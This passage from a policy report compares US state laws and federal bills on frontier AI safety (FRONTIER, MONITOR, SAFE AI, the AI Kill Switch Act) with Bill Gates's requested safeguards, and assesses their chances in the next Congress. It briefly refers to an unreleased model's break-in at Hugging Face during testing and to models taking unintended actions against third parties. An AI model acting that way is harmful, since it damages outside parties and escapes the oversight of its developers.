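Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the **FRONTIER Act** and introduced it in July. It uses the same computing threshold as California, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would require safety frameworks, outside assessments and incident reports from developers. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic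 risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. It grew out of a June draft that would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed in a letter. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would instead set minimum federal requirements and let states go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

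Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder to say whether a state law that makes companies publish their test results is more protective than a federal law that requires audits but keeps the findings confidential. Courts might take years to settle such questions.

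The revised FRONTIER Act is still the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, has proposed the **MONITOR Act**, which would create a licensing system. Developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it, and independent organisations would verify its safety. Schiff had said in October that there was "just too much profit motive" and that companies which put safety first risked falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Gates makes much the same argument about incentives, but Schiff proposes stricter rules in response.

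The **SAFE AI Act** is the strictest of the three. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final text, that could have let Hugging Face seek damages from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had been careless.

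The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This goes well beyond the seven steps in Gates's letter but is close to the November essay by Amodei that Gates endorsed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties, incident reporting and targeted emergency powers.

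The bills would treat Heron differently. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would find its ability to help with pathogens before the company's engineers began using it. Under MONITOR, the company could use Heron internally but would need approval to sell it. Under FRONTIER, outside assessors might well discover the problem, but the commerce secretary would have to show that the danger was imminent. The developer could reply that Heron refuses such requests in ordinary use and that nobody has yet got round the refusals. FRONTIER would therefore work better against an emergency already under way than against the slowly growing risk that worries Gates.

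Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing to comply. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it. A system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a single model rather than a whole product such as ChatGPT, every new model would be exempt at first.

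### What Gates would get

The table compares the safeguards Gates has requested since August with American law and the bills before Congress.

| Gates's request | US law in force | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Developers share safety evaluations with the government before release | Partly: California requires a public summary by the time of release | MONITOR and SAFE AI require testing before release; FRONTIER requires outside assessment |
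| Developers report serious incidents | California, within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours from January 2027 | FRONTIER and SAFE AI |
| Regulators can restrict dangerous models | No power specific to frontier safety | All three main bills |
| Powerful models must not have removable safeguards | No | No explicit ban reported |
| Developers keep records of what people do with their models | No | None reported |
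| The government reviews AI that could help design dangerous molecules | No | FRONTIER, but only above its computing threshold |
| One executive body directs AI policy and develops standards | No | Partly: a Commerce regulator for frontier models |
| Children's AI companions have age checks and design limits | Partly: California has some design rules | Partly: the SAFE KIDS Act |
| The country has an early warning system for cyber and biological attacks | No | Proposals for AI-based cyber defence |

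State law comes closest to Gates's request on incident reporting, but Infobae's *Bill Gates promueve regular la IA con siete reglas* (2026) reports that he wants companies to use one standardised system. A developer could have to file different reports on the same event with California, New York and the European Union, and might not have to file any with the federal government. State law also partly meets his request for disclosure, because a public summary shows outsiders some of the results. But the summary may omit details that a government specialist would need, and the state may receive it no earlier than customers do.

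California also has a law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine. The law doesn't require the reliable age checks Gates wants. Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, have proposed national rules on design and parental controls in the SAFE KIDS Act. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill as a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.

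No existing law gives the federal government power to block models on safety grounds, but bills in Congress would. The bills would also give the government a bigger role in setting standards for evaluations. However, a Commerce Department regulator would have no obvious authority over the health or labour departments, so it would be a narrower body than the one Gates has in mind. On early warning, the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate work on security flaws that AI discovers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Gold Eagle covers only part of the cyber problem and doesn't address biological threats.

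Gates's requests for a ban on removable safeguards and for records of how people use models seem to have no real counterpart in any existing law or bill. Hashim and colleagues mention neither in their comparison. The closest proposal to the ban comes from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, who wants to prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). (His bill is also called the SAFE AI Act, but it is a different bill.) It would target the tools people use to remove safeguards, while Gates wants to stop developers from releasing models whose safeguards can be removed. A licensing authority could get the same result as Gates's ban by refusing to approve powerful open-weight models, but that would be at its discretion.

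These two requests are aimed most directly at criminals and terrorists, the people Gates told NBC he was most worried about. The bills in Congress mainly address what developers build and how models behave, probably because the July incident was a failure of that kind. The rules on dangerous molecules have a similar gap. Training ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing power at which California's law and the FRONTIER Act begin to apply.

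### Can any of this become law?

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November and will take control of both chambers in January. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though a voter angry about electricity bills could give that answer without caring about safety evaluations.

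The Democrats' House majority is enough to pass a bill there. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

Republican support has been strongest for milder bills. Three Republicans sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That version would have stopped states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Trahan has since changed the bill to let them do so, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though the two are still talking. Pre-empting state laws may be the concession most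 likely to attract Republicans and technology companies, but Democrats have become much less willing to make it. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, says he would reject a bill that prevents states from going beyond federal standards.

Trump could sign a bill, or let it become law without his signature. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which included protecting children and keeping electricity prices down. On that basis, a children's chatbot law looks like the easiest of Gates's requests to pass. Frontier safety is harder, but the administration has already moved some way towards compelling developers to act. Its SI Force, a White House body on "super intelligence", has given frontier developers until 31 December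 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues argue that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump may still dislike it, because a statute would restrict how his officials use a power they now exercise as they please.

Congress could also put safety rules into a bill that the president badly wants. Members of both parties are already trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed a defence bill in his first term, but Congress overrode him in January 2021, its only override of that term. The large bipartisan majority that supports the armed forces might also pass a modest AI provision as part of the bill, but it would be less likely to pass a licensing system.

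The outgoing Congress has little time left to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. Eleven parts of that package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had yet reached the floor. Lieu still wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January has to start again in the new Congress.

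Democrats haven't settled who will handle AI after that. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Senators haven't decided whether to create their own committee either, AP reports. A single committee would take months to set up, but it could write a coherent bill faster. With no such committee in place, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as a single bill.

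Fried's report on Gates's letter, published the same morning, included no response from any lawmaker. Shortly before, Gates had told an Axios event that he expected significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years, and that he hoped they would get the country to "wake up". He wants the next Congress to act in its first 100 days, which end in mid-April 2027. If it passed the SAFE AI Act at that deadline, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not apply until October 2028, 18 months later.
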